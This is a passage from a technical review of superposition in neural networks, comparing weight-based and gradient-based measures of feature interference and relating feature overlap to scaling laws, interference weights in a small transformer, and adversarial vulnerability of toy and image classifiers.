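If feature 1 has the value 1, the neuron's activation is 2. The neuron then contributes 1 to output 1, which is correct, and 4 to output 2, which should be zero. If feature 2 has the value −1, the activation is 1/2, and the neuron contributes the correct 1 to output 2 and an unwanted 1/4 to output 1. With symmetric storage, both unwanted contributions would be 1.

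The network now has one small and one very large interference term instead of two moderate ones. A second neuron counters the large term by strongly suppressing output 2 when feature 1 is positive. This pushes the total below zero, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. As with the antipodal pair, the suppression does little harm unless both features are present.

Gram matrices and G are symmetric, so they cannot fully represent this arrangement. For the first neuron alone, W^T W = [4, −1; −1, 1/4] and J^T J = [17, −4.25; −4.25, 1.06]. The cosine between the two features is −1 in both matrices, as it is for symmetric storage. Only the Jacobian itself shows that the leak from feature 1 into output 2 is sixteen times as large as the leak from feature 2 into output 1.

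### When the measures should agree

Weight decay largely removes the freedom to choose A in a linear network. It penalizes the sum of the squared weights in W and U. This sum depends on A and, for a given function, is smallest when the layers are balanced. When they are balanced, G equals (W^T W)², as in the tied network, so the function completely determines W^T W.

This changes both counterexamples. In the 60-degree network, the squared weights sum to 4.67, and they fall to 4 if the directions open to 90 degrees, which makes W^T W the identity. In the network that adds two features, the squared weights sum to 4, and they fall towards 2.83 as both features collapse onto a single hidden direction, which makes every entry of W^T W 0.71. G stays the same throughout, so W^T W comes to agree with it. In the addition network, W^T W therefore acquires G's weakness, because it now has a large overlap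 that the task requires.

With hidden ReLUs, weight decay fixes only the scale of each neuron, by giving its incoming and outgoing weights equal norms. The measures should therefore differ most in networks trained from large initial weights without weight decay, and in networks whose hidden neurons switch on and off often. One could test the predictions in the table by training small untied networks.

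| Network | Encoder Gram matrix W^T W | Average gradient outer product G |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no weight decay, several runs that learn the same function | Varies with the initial weights | Same in every run |
| Linear, trained to convergence with weight decay | Equals the square root of G | Same in every run that learns the same function |
| Accurate reconstruction, no more features than dimensions, no weight decay | Can have large overlaps | Nearly diagonal |
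| One linear output that adds several features | Overlap depends on the initial weights without weight decay, and is large with it | Large overlap in both cases |
| Hidden ReLUs with asymmetric storage | Does not show which feature disturbs the other | Does not show it either, and also depends on which neurons and outputs are on |

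## What changes when layers are stacked

In a linear network with one hidden layer, the product UW shows how every feature affects every output. A language model has an embedding table that turns tokens into activations, dozens of layers that change those activations, and an unembedding matrix that turns the final activations into logits. A weight measure usually covers one of these parts or the connection between two of them. The average gradient outer product G covers the whole path from input to output but does not separate the steps.

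### Local and end-to-end measurement

Three linear layers and two features are enough to show the difference. Suppose the first layer lets feature 2 leak into feature 1's place at half strength:

B = [1, 0.5; 0, 1].

If the other two layers are the identity, the Jacobian is B and G = B^T B = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1.25]. Moving the leak to the second or third layer gives the same G. If the leak is in the first layer and the third layer is B^-1 = [1, −0.5; 0, 1], the third layer subtracts the leak and G becomes the identity, but the first layer's Gram matrix is still [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1.25]. The local measure can therefore include an overlap that never reaches the output, and G measures the net effect without showing which layer it came from.

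Gradients taken at each layer recover some of the missing detail. The layerwise matrix G_2 uses derivatives with respect to the second layer's input. It is the identity if the leak is in the first layer, and has 0.5 off its diagonal if the leak is in the second. Comparing successive layers locates the leak, but only if we know the feature directions at each layer. If we don't, an invertible change of hidden coordinates can move the leak from one layer to another without changing the function.

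Later layers can also correct the small errors that could build up from layer to layer when a network computes with overlapping features. Shi and colleagues review designs for such networks. One design follows each computing layer with a ReLU layer that rounds the features back to clean values. So far there is only a proof sketch that this works, and it covers all but a negligible fraction of the allowed inputs. A second design chains layers without accumulating any error if at most two features are active. Both designs use hand-chosen weights, so they show that correction is possible but not that training produces it.

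Rounding creates a problem for gradients. Consider features that are either 0 or 1, and the function

r(z) = ReLU(2z − 0.5) − ReLU(2z − 1.5),

which gives 0 for any z up to 0.25 and 1 for any z from 0.75 upwards. If leaks change each feature by at most 0.2, this function removes them completely. It is also flat at every value that occurs, so all the derivatives are zero and G is the zero matrix. G correctly shows no interference, but it also shows no signal, although switching a feature on changes its output from 0 to 1.

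In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. A feature written into this sum stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it. Several layers may also build up one feature gradually. The bounds on overlap from the toy model apply to one set of activations with m dimensions, and Shi and colleagues found no published bound for features spread over several layers. For such features, it is unclear which number of dimensions to compare with the number of features.

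### Overlap in the unembedding

The most prominent weight-based claim about large language models concerns only the unembedding. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that overlap between token directions is an important reason why the loss of language models falls as a power of their size.

They used the tied autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, but made some features more common than others. Feature i is on with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a few features dominate when α is large. They varied the width m and used weight decay to control how many features the network represented. The network dropped rare features under positive weight decay, but kept nearly all features under negative weight decay, which pushes every feature direction towards length 1.

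When the network drops features, its loss is roughly proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1 and the network keeps the m most common features, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). The exponent depends on the data, and the loss doesn't follow a power law unless the feature frequencies do.

When the network keeps all its features, the loss comes from their overlaps. For n directions of length 1, dividing the minimum sum of squared overlaps, n(n − m)/m, by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives

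mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. With 50,000 features, the bound is 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the interference and, in the toy networks, the loss.

Only about m²/2 directions can have equal overlaps of the minimum size, so beyond that number the rarer features must overlap more. In the trained networks, the loss exponent was approximately the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the inverse-width rule no longer holds when α exceeds about 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed this pattern and explained its two extremes, but did not derive the transition between them.

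For real models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding as that feature's direction. They examined four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared cosine between rows fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, within the range where the toy model predicts an inverse-width law. They then fitted the loss on four text datasets with

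L = C/m^a + L_0,

where L_0 depends on the dataset and the model family but not on the size. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than the loss exponent. Random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared cosine of 1/m, so the overlap result alone does not show that training arranged the tokens well or that their overlap affects the loss. The unembedding is also a decoder, and its Gram matrix does not show which activations it receives from earlier layers. The evidence that overlap affects the loss is the loss exponent, together with Liu and colleagues' argument that small overlaps add to the loss in proportion to their squares.

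Depth complicates that evidence, because wider models in these families also tend to have more layers. Liu and colleagues write the size-dependent part of the loss as a function of width plus an unspecified function of depth. They argue that the two terms should be similar in size when a model's shape is near optimal, so the total could still fall roughly as 1/m. But then the fitted exponent can't show how much of the improvement came from reducing overlap. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that the measurements support an interpretation of the unembedding without identifying what drives the loss throughout the network. Sun and colleagues object on practical grounds that, with a fixed number of parameters, a wider model must have fewer layers, so a law about width alone does not determine the best shape.

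### Virtual weights

Researchers study connections between layers by multiplying the matrices along the path from one feature to another. Suppose an early layer writes feature i into the residual stream along direction d_i, and a later layer reads feature j along direction e_j. The virtual weight from i to j is the inner product e_j^T d_i. It plays the same role as an entry of UW, except that the two layers can be far apart.

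Shi and colleagues describe when a virtual weight has an exact meaning. The MLPs, the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons, are nonlinear, so researchers replace each one with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate it with sparse features. In this replacement model, if feature j is active, feature i's direct contribution to j's input is the strength of i times the virtual weight. This calculation holds fixed the attention patterns, which control how the model moves information between tokens. It also leaves out indirect paths through other features, and it describes the original model only as well as the transcoders imitate the MLPs.

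Virtual weights have their own form of superposition. The n² virtual weights between n early features and n late ones all pass through the m dimensions of the residual stream, so their matrix has rank at most m. If the task requires connections whose matrix has a higher rank, the virtual weights cannot match them exactly. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this weight superposition, and calls the unwanted connections interference weights.

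Their first example is again the tied autoencoder, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2% of the time. They treat it as 100 small circuits that should each copy one feature. The virtual weights are then the entries of H, with intended connections on the diagonal and interference weights off it.

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight: the difference between a virtual weight and the weight that a network with enough room would have, or a virtual weight whose removal does not raise the loss. They mainly use the second. When they retrained the network from a different random initialization, the intended weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated.

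Interference is harder to recognize in the second example. An untied network is trained to compute y = ReLU(Ax + v) for 128 features compressed into 16 dimensions, where A is a random matrix with mostly zero entries and every entry of v is −0.1. After training, the intended weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff separated them. An earlier study of a one-layer language model found the same kind of overlap for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text.

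They then tried scores that weight a connection by how often it is active, by its average effect, or by its effect on targets that are themselves strongly active. To check the scores, they treated a weight as intended if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores looked more promising when judged by how much of the total reduction in loss they preserved than by how many intended weights they found.

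They ask readers to treat all of this as preliminary and give an example where the separation fails. If two features lie in opposite directions along one dimension and the network must double both, a single weight of 2 doubles both, and that weight is not a sum of one part for each feature.

### A harmful weight in a trained transformer

Interference weights also appear in a model trained on real text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalization, so every path is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept its errors as a separate correction. They then multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits,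 which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever that weight changes a prediction on the training data, it makes the prediction worse.

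Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, this is

½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

where p_j is the probability the model gives to token j. They estimated this for every virtual weight using about 537 million tokens of text. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it. For the same kind of weight, it is

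E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + s w c_j],

where c_j is 1 if token j is the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Two made-up weights illustrate the scores. When its source is present with s = 1, the first adds 3 to the logit of a token that has a probability of one in a million and is never correct. Its effectiveness on those inputs is 0.0000045, and removing it lowers the loss by about a millionth of a nat (the unit of loss based on natural logarithms). The second adds only 1, but to a token that has a probability of 0.3 and is correct 30% of the time. Its effectiveness is 0.105, more than 20,000 times as high, and removing it raises the loss by 0.09 nats.

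The real weight from "IN" to "utions" resembles the first of these. It was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top continuations were also in capitals.

Large virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were already helpful ones that pointed to pieces of Chinese characters. But the largest weights for a feature that responds to the ends of French words pointed to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

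The pattern across the whole model was similar. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The most effective weights were all helpful, and within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm from harmful weights was about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones. These totals come from removing one weight at a time, so they do not measure how much loss all the interference causes together.

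Removing the least effective weights raised the loss only slightly at first. The table shows the increase on new text, where the model's original loss was 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Most of the virtual weights have little effect on what the model does, however large they are, but the rest do not form a simple circuit. In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, which would be about 158 million in the whole model. Preserving 90% of the total benefit would still take about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser picture. They also stopped training while the loss was still falling, so a fully trained model might contain less interference.

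### What activations and gradients add

The factor p_j(1 − p_j) in the effectiveness formula is a gradient, the derivative of token j's probability with respect to its logit. Effectiveness therefore combines the size of a connection, which is all a virtual weight contains, with the activity of its source and the sensitivity of the output.

G also lacks some of this information. If computed for this transformer, G would include the misleading virtual weight in the derivative of the "utions" logit with respect to "IN". G treats equal changes in the logits of impossible and likely tokens the same.

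Sun and colleagues define a matrix that treats these changes differently:

K = E[J^T (diag(p) − p p^T) J],

where J is the Jacobian of the logits and p lists the token probabilities. The matrix in the middle is the Fisher information of the output probabilities, and Turner and colleagues use the same matrix to define effectiveness. For a small random nudge to the input, the trace of K determines the average change in the predicted distribution. K cannot exceed half of the corresponding matrix for unscaled logits in any direction, and can be far smaller if the nudges mainly affect unlikely tokens.

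Even K would not remove the "utions" weight entirely. After a fragment such as "sol", "utions" is a likely continuation, and nudging the input towards "IN" would raise its probability further. K includes that hypothetical nudge even though "IN" is absent from the text, whereas effectiveness excludes it because s is zero when the source is absent. Measuring realised rather than potential interference therefore requires activations as well as gradients.

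Gradients do have an advantage when several paths affect the same target. Turner and colleagues examined a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, which suggested that it tracked position in the text. But position also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancelled: when one rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99. The useful weights were the negative ones from spaces, which stopped the feature from responding to spaces. A derivative sums the effects of all the paths before the result is squared or compared, so it can reflect a cancellation that a list of separate virtual weights obscures.

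Some weight-based methods also apply to more than a single pair of layers. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components, each of which should be needed for only a few inputs, and some versions allow a component to span several matrices. Shi and colleagues report that one version split the weights of a language model with about 67 million parameters, but removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components still changed the output drastically. No one has yet tested whether these methods separate intended connections from interference in a case where the answer is known.

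### How overlap compounds with depth

Another difficulty with end-to-end gradients in deep networks is that G can change with depth even when the first layer's geometry does not. For a balanced linear network with L layers, Tansley and colleagues proved that G = (W_1^T W_1)^L. The numbers below are a new calculation from that theorem, not a result in their paper, and hold only for balanced linear networks.

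Take two inputs whose directions in the first layer have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, so that

W_1^T W_1 = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1].

We can build a balanced network of any depth by giving every layer the same symmetric matrix, [0.97, 0.26; 0.26, 0.97], whose square is the Gram matrix above. The table shows the effect on G.

| Layers | G | Cosine between the two inputs' effects | Off-diagonal ratio | Effective rank | F |
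|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1] | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| 2 | [1.25, 1; 1, 1.25] | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.22 | 2.26 |
| 3 | [1.75, 1.63; 1.63, 1.75] | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 3.38 |
| 5 | [3.81, 3.78; 3.78, 3.81] | 0.99 | 0.496 | 1.01 | 7.59 |

The first-layer Gram matrix has eigenvalues of 1.5 for the sum of the inputs and 0.5 for their difference. In G these become 1.5^L and 0.5^L, so each layer strengthens the sum and weakens the difference. After five layers, the two inputs move the outputs in directions only about 7 degrees apart. The off-diagonal ratio approaches 0.5, the highest value possible with two inputs.

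Depth alone can therefore raise the ratio. The deeper networks in the table repeat the same step without representing more features or learning new structure in the data, so a high ratio need not indicate the reusable structure that Sun and colleagues inferred from it in May.

F also depends on the overall scale. If we halve every entry of the first-layer Gram matrix and adjust the other layers to match, F falls from 0.79 with one layer to 0.24 with five, but the ratios in the table do not change.

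The first layer of a trained network can vary with the network's depth. If balanced networks of different depths L all learn the linear function with G = [1.25, 1; 1, 1.25], then G and its off-diagonal ratio are the same for all of them, but their first layers must differ because W_1^T W_1 = G^(1/L). The off-diagonal ratio of the first-layer Gram matrix is 0.39 with one layer, 0.20 with two and 0.04 with five. The deeper networks would appear to have less superposition if we looked only at the first layer, although all of them compute the same function.

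Depth can also affect which function a network learns. Tansley and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding linear layers, trained with weight decay, favoured functions that vary along only a few input directions. Such functions have a low effective rank and usually a high off-diagonal ratio. None of these results gives an exact rule for transformers, where layers are nonlinear and add their outputs to the residual stream. But they mean that comparisons between networks of different depths must separate three possible causes of a higher ratio: repeated amplification, a different learned function, and more overlap between features.

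### Observations that would favour each account

The weight account predicts that overlap at a narrow point in the network limits performance. One test would vary the width m of the residual stream while holding the number of layers and the training data fixed. If overlap in the unembedding drives the loss, the part of the loss that depends on width should fall roughly as 1/m. A stricter test would keep the width fixed and change how often different features occur. The toy model of Liu and colleagues predicts that the exponent stays the same until the frequencies become too uneven, and then changes.

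Changing depth at a fixed width would test how much a local measure, such as overlap in the unembedding, leaves out. If extra layers lowered the loss while that overlap stayed the same, the improvement would have to come from elsewhere in the network. This would show that the weight account of width is incomplete, but it would not refute it.

To test the gradient account, Sun and colleagues propose changing how a network responds to errors without changing its architecture, then checking whether F and the loss move together. They also predict that if a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times, makes better predictions with more passes and no added parameters, F should fall. Repeated improvements without a fall in F would count against their explanation, once differences in output scale had been ruled out. Varying the number of passes would be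 particularly informative because it can change the end-to-end computation while the stored weights stay the same size.

The clearest reason to measure interference end to end would be that later layers correct it. To test this, researchers could find pairs of features that overlap strongly at one layer and often occur together, then check whether the overlap causes errors in the output. If it does not, they could disable the later components that seem to cancel it. Errors involving those pairs should then appear. If disabling the components made no difference, the overlap was probably harmless for another reason, such as later layers being insensitive to it.

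Researchers could run a test that both simple measures might fail. For the same small transformer, they could compute the virtual weights, the entries of G and the effectiveness scores, then compare how well each predicts the change in loss when a connection is removed. Turner and colleagues have already shown that effectiveness does better than the size of the virtual weights. If G did no better than size, the advantage of effectiveness would come mostly from information about which features are active. If G did nearly as well as effectiveness, sensitivity alone would account for most of that advantage.

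## Adversarial examples as a test of the link between weights and gradients

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. For instance, pixel changes too small for a person to notice may make a classifier label a photograph of a truck as a car. Attackers usually find these changes by following gradients with respect to the input, so they exploit the sensitivity measured by the Jacobian J. If superposition causes this sensitivity, overlap in the weights should predict which small changes cause the largest errors, and how large those errors are.

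### The most damaging change in the tied network

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ of length ε to the input of the tied toy autoencoder, f(x) = ReLU(Hx + b), and wants to move output i as far as possible. While output i stays on, it moves by exactly

Σ_j H_ij δ_j,

which is the inner product of δ with row i of H. Call this row H_i. For a δ of fixed length, the inner product is largest when δ points along H_i, so

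δ = ε H_i / |H_i|

change in output i = ε |H_i|, where |H_i|² = Σ_j H_ij².

The gradient gives the same direction, because in Sun and colleagues' formula J = D_x H, row i of J equals row i of H whenever output i is on.

If feature i overlaps with no other feature and H_ii = 1, the best attack changes feature i itself and moves its output by ε. In the regular pentagon, row i of H is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) up to ordering, with length 1.58, so the best attack moves the output by 1.58ε. An attacker who changes only the other four features can still move the output by 1.22ε, although its correct value has not changed.

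The squared length of the row is also the denominator of the feature's dimensionality, H_ii² / Σ_j H_ij². When H_ii = 1, the largest squared change in the output is therefore ε² divided by the dimensionality. This is twice as large for a feature in an antipodal pair as for an isolated feature, and 2.5 times as large for a feature in the pentagon. In this network, the weights predict the direction and size of the damage.

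Gradients are less reliable when an output is off. If the value entering the ReLU is −0.1, raising it by 0.3 turns the output on, but the derivative at the starting point is zero. Elhage and colleagues encountered this problem, known as gradient masking, when they attacked very sparse toy networks by gradient descent. They instead calculated an attack from each row of H and kept the most damaging one. The first evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples came from these attacks calculated from the weights, which also work where the local gradient is zero.

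These attacks were limited to a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension, which Elhage and colleagues measured as the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions divided by m. The algebra above predicts this, because in a tight frame of n unit-length directions, the number of features per dimension and the squared damage relative to an isolated feature both equal n/m. The experiment shows that the calculation still holds in trained networks with biases and ReLUs, but it is not an independent test of the theory. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to extend the result to real networks, for which other explanations of adversarial vulnerability already existed.

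### Changing superposition and robustness separately

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment in both directions. They trained 30 tied networks, each with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. To change the amount of superposition, they varied how often each feature appeared in the training data, from every input to a tenth of them. When they calculated attacks from the weights, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

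In their main experiments, Gorton and Lewis used a different attack, which adds a little noise to avoid gradient masking and then takes one step along the gradient of the reconstruction error. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dipped where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip.

One possible reason is that the two outputs of an antipodal pair are never on together. When one is on, the largest eigenvalue of J^T J is 2, so an attack can move the outputs by a squared distance of at most 2ε². If both could be on, J^T J would be H² and the limit would be 4ε². Arrangements with positive overlaps can have several outputs on at once, which gives an attack more outputs to change. If this explanation is right, predicting the dip requires knowing the pattern of active outputs, which affects the Jacobian but does not appear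 in H.

Changing how often features occur also changes the data on which the networks are attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should lead them to underestimate the effect, because sparser inputs activate fewer outputs and leave fewer gradients to follow. In their second experiment, they avoided this problem by keeping the sparsity fixed and changing the robustness, training new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs (adversarial training). These networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity. In the pair whose matrices they compared, the mean overlap in H was about twice as large in the ordinary network.

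The robust networks were often less vulnerable than expected from their features per dimension, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their total. But features per dimension also falls when directions get shorter, and shorter directions make the outputs less sensitive to any change in the input. The measure does not distinguish between representing fewer features and representing the same features more weakly.

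### Which features robust training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) addressed this by counting dropped features, defined as those whose directions are shorter than 0.01. The network again had 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi multiplied the strengths of 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, so that the weak features would be "non-robust", or easy for a small change to disrupt. At all four sparsity levels, from 0.78 to 0.90, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features after adversarial training. At the two highest levels, it dropped none after ordinary training.

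The design makes this outcome likely. The attacks were about a tenth as long as an average input, and strong features account for most of an input's length. Going by Elimadi's settings, an attack is roughly five to eight times as large as an active weak feature, so it can overwrite that feature completely. A network that ignores weak features loses little accuracy and removes a way for attackers to disturb the strong ones. The experiment shows how robust training can reduce superposition, but not whether features in real images divide into strong and weak ones this way.

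When all features had the same strength, adversarial training also dropped more features. However, Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels because the effect appeared consistently there. At lower sparsity both kinds of training dropped most features, and at higher sparsity both kept all of them.

Elimadi's other measurements are harder to interpret. The measure of superposition is the total squared length of the directions divided by 20, which has the same ambiguity as in Gorton and Lewis's study. Elimadi also reports that dropped features interfere more than retained ones, but the formula for interference uses WW^T, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units. The overlaps between features are in the 100 × 100 matrix W^T W. The text describes overlaps between columns of W, so the formula may be a misprint. Even with the right matrix, rescaling a direction of almost zero length to length 1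 would make its overlaps largely arbitrary. The exact match between the dropped features and the weak ones does not depend on these measurements.

### Classes that share dimensions

Reconstruction is an unusual setting for adversarial examples, because changing an input feature also changes what the network should return. To avoid this difficulty, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a classification task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The correct class can be recalculated after any change to the input, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

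Their network has a separate encoder W and decoder U, with fewer hidden dimensions than classes and no ReLU. Let u_a be the row of U that reads class a. A change δ raises the score of class b relative to class a by

(u_b − u_a)^T W δ,

so the best attack points along W^T (u_b − u_a). This is the difference between two rows of UW, which is the Jacobian of the network. The attack therefore depends on neither the encoder Gram matrix nor the decoder Gram matrix alone. In the trained networks, however, the directions that wrote and read each class nearly coincided. The networks were almost tied, so the overlaps between class directions predicted the attacks too.

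Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the attacks found by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input up the gradient of the loss while keeping the total change small. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual attacks was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored about zero.

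Most of this agreement follows from the algebra, because when only one rival class has appreciable probability, the gradient of the loss points exactly along W^T (u_b − u_a). An attack that searches at random without using gradients is a better test, and in the largest network it had a similarity of 0.55 with the prediction.

Several controls support a causal role for overlap in this task. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned orthogonal directions and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With 2 dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% for 4 classes to 11.1% for 8, and with 5 dimensions it fell from 87.2% for 10 classes to 33.5% for 20. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay orthogonal to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that the first control changes the width relative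 to the number of classes. It does not compare overlapping and orthogonal features at the same width, because that comparison is impossible with more features than dimensions.

The form of an attack depends on the overlaps between individual features, not only on the number of features per dimension. Take three classes in a plane with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged, because class 3 overlaps equally with both. If the third direction is (1, −1)/√2 instead, the best attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2. Both networks have three directions of length 1 in two dimensions, so only the overlaps explain the difference.

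These overlaps also affect whether an attack on one network works on another. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two networks have the same best attacks if a rotation or reflection maps the directions of one onto those of the other. For each of three kinds of data, they then trained ten networks with 7 classes in 2 dimensions, each from a different random seed, and tested attacks on all 45 pairs. The table also shows how similar the class directions were between seeds, measured in slightly smaller networks with 6 classes.

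| Correlations in the data | Similarity of the overlaps between seeds | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Around a ring of all the classes | 0.92 | 98% |

The correlations constrain how the classes are arranged, so separately trained networks learn similar overlaps and share weaknesses. Networks can also share weaknesses without matching Gram matrices, because untied networks with different encoder Gram matrices can have the same UW and therefore the same best attacks. The trained networks were nearly tied, so the experiment cannot show whether their shared weaknesses come from similar Gram matrices or from similar UW.

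### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer before the class scores and treated the ten rows of the final weight matrix as the class directions. For each successful attack from a source class to a target class, they made two lists of score changes for the other eight classes. The first was estimated from input gradients, and the second was predicted from the overlap between rows of that matrix, assuming the attack moved the narrow layer's activations straight from the source direction to the target direction.

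| Width of the narrow layer | Mean absolute cosine between classes | Correlation between the two lists | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With a narrow layer, overlap in the final weights predicts the side effects of an attack well, with an observed correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a successful attack must favour the target over the source. If class directions are spread evenly around a circle, a random movement that favours the target gives a correlation of about 0.64 on average. The observed value is clearly higher than this baseline, which is a fairer comparison than zero.

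The theory also predicts the low correlation at width 10. Ten unit vectors that are as far apart as possible have pairwise cosines of −1/9, or 0.11 in absolute value, close to the measured 0.12. In that arrangement, every other class overlaps equally with the source and the target, so there are no side effects to predict.

Yet the widest network was just as easy to fool. The attacks overturned about 80% of the initially correct answers at width 2 and about 85% at width 10. Narrower networks were less accurate on blurred or noisy images, but accuracy under attack stayed flat across widths, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is not simply a result of reduced capacity. The same results show that overlap in the final layer, which predicts part of an attack's direction, does not predict its success. Overlap in earlier layers might explain the rest, but the experiment did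 not measure it.

The correlation does not require a narrow layer. In transformers without one, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance before the final layer from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Researchers have to estimate the features in earlier layers. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had been adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active units, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, although adversarial training could also make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons. They could not change superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they tested whether robustness affects superposition but not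 whether superposition affects robustness.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that adversarial training sometimes increases the effective number of features, as estimated with sparse autoencoders, contrary to the prediction that it always reduces the number. On tasks with two classes, the number rose to as much as twice its original value, while on tasks with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them.

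The two results need not contradict each other. Gorton and Lewis measured how accurately a fixed number of active units can reconstruct the activations, while the effective number of features measures how evenly activity is spread across all the units. Robust training might make the reconstruction more accurate and also spread activity more evenly. Both measures are proxies, and neither measures the overlap that an attack would exploit.

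### Fragility without superposition

A network can also be fragile when it represents only one feature. Suppose a classifier gives each of 10,000 independent pixels a weight of 0.01 and chooses the label from the sign of the weighted sum. If each pixel has mean 0 and variance 1, so does the sum. Adding 0.01 to every pixel changes the image by only about 1% of its length as a vector, but it raises the sum by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1, which flips the label of about a third of images.

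The classifier stores one feature in one dimension, so nothing interferes with it. It is vulnerable because many small effects in the same direction add up, which is a long-standing explanation of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes attacks possible and argue that superposition determines which directions are sensitive. Here, however, the single feature's weights determine the direction. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

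The gradient account fits this example too easily, because the off-diagonal ratio is close to 1 in any network that only adds up many inputs equally, even though there is only one feature. Most attacks are designed to follow gradients, so finding that they do cannot confirm that gradients measure superposition.

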